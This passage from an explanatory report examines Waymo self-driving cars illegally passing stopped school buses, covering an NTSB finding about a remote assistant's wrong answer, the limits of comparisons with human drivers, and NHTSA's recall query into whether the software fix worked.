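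The violation on 12 January differed from the pattern in the recall filing. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five non-Waymo vehicles also passed the bus.

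A test of the driving software alone could have rated this scene a success until the assistant's answer arrived. The assistant was part of the system that drove past the bus, so the tests have to include assistants and their mistakes.

#### The comparison with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). An assistant chief of Austin's school police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning." By comparison, the police had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, and about 98% of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second.

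The 98% figure compares individual drivers, who may meet a few stopped buses a month, with a whole fleet that shares the same software, so it does not show that people drive better around school buses. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter, but neither the school police's figures nor Waymo's public statements give that rate for both groups. The police still have a point about correction, because a software update should change every car in the fleet, whereas a ticket changes the behaviour of one driver. A repeated violation after an update is therefore a reason to look for a cause that the update missed.

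#### The position in November 2026

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. The problem continued, but the update may still have had some effect. The fault had been on the road for only about two months before the update was complete, so incidents had much more time to accumulate afterwards. A query is a request for information, and NHTSA has not found that the fix failed.

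Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If that record is complete and covers about 20 school weeks, the upper bound on the citation rate is 3/20, or 0.15 a week. That is a tenth of the rate Austin alone recorded in autumn 2025, and would be good evidence that Waymo's later changes worked. But citations miss some incidents. The first known case led to none, and Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many places have no enforcement cameras on their school buses.

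The query was still open in late November, when Waymo announced two more recalls, one for driving into closed freeway lanes and one for how its cars responded to police directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had stopped driving on US freeways while it worked on the closed-lane problem. The most useful evidence on the school buses would be the number of encounters and illegal passes under each software version, with incidents that began with a remote assistant's answer counted separately.
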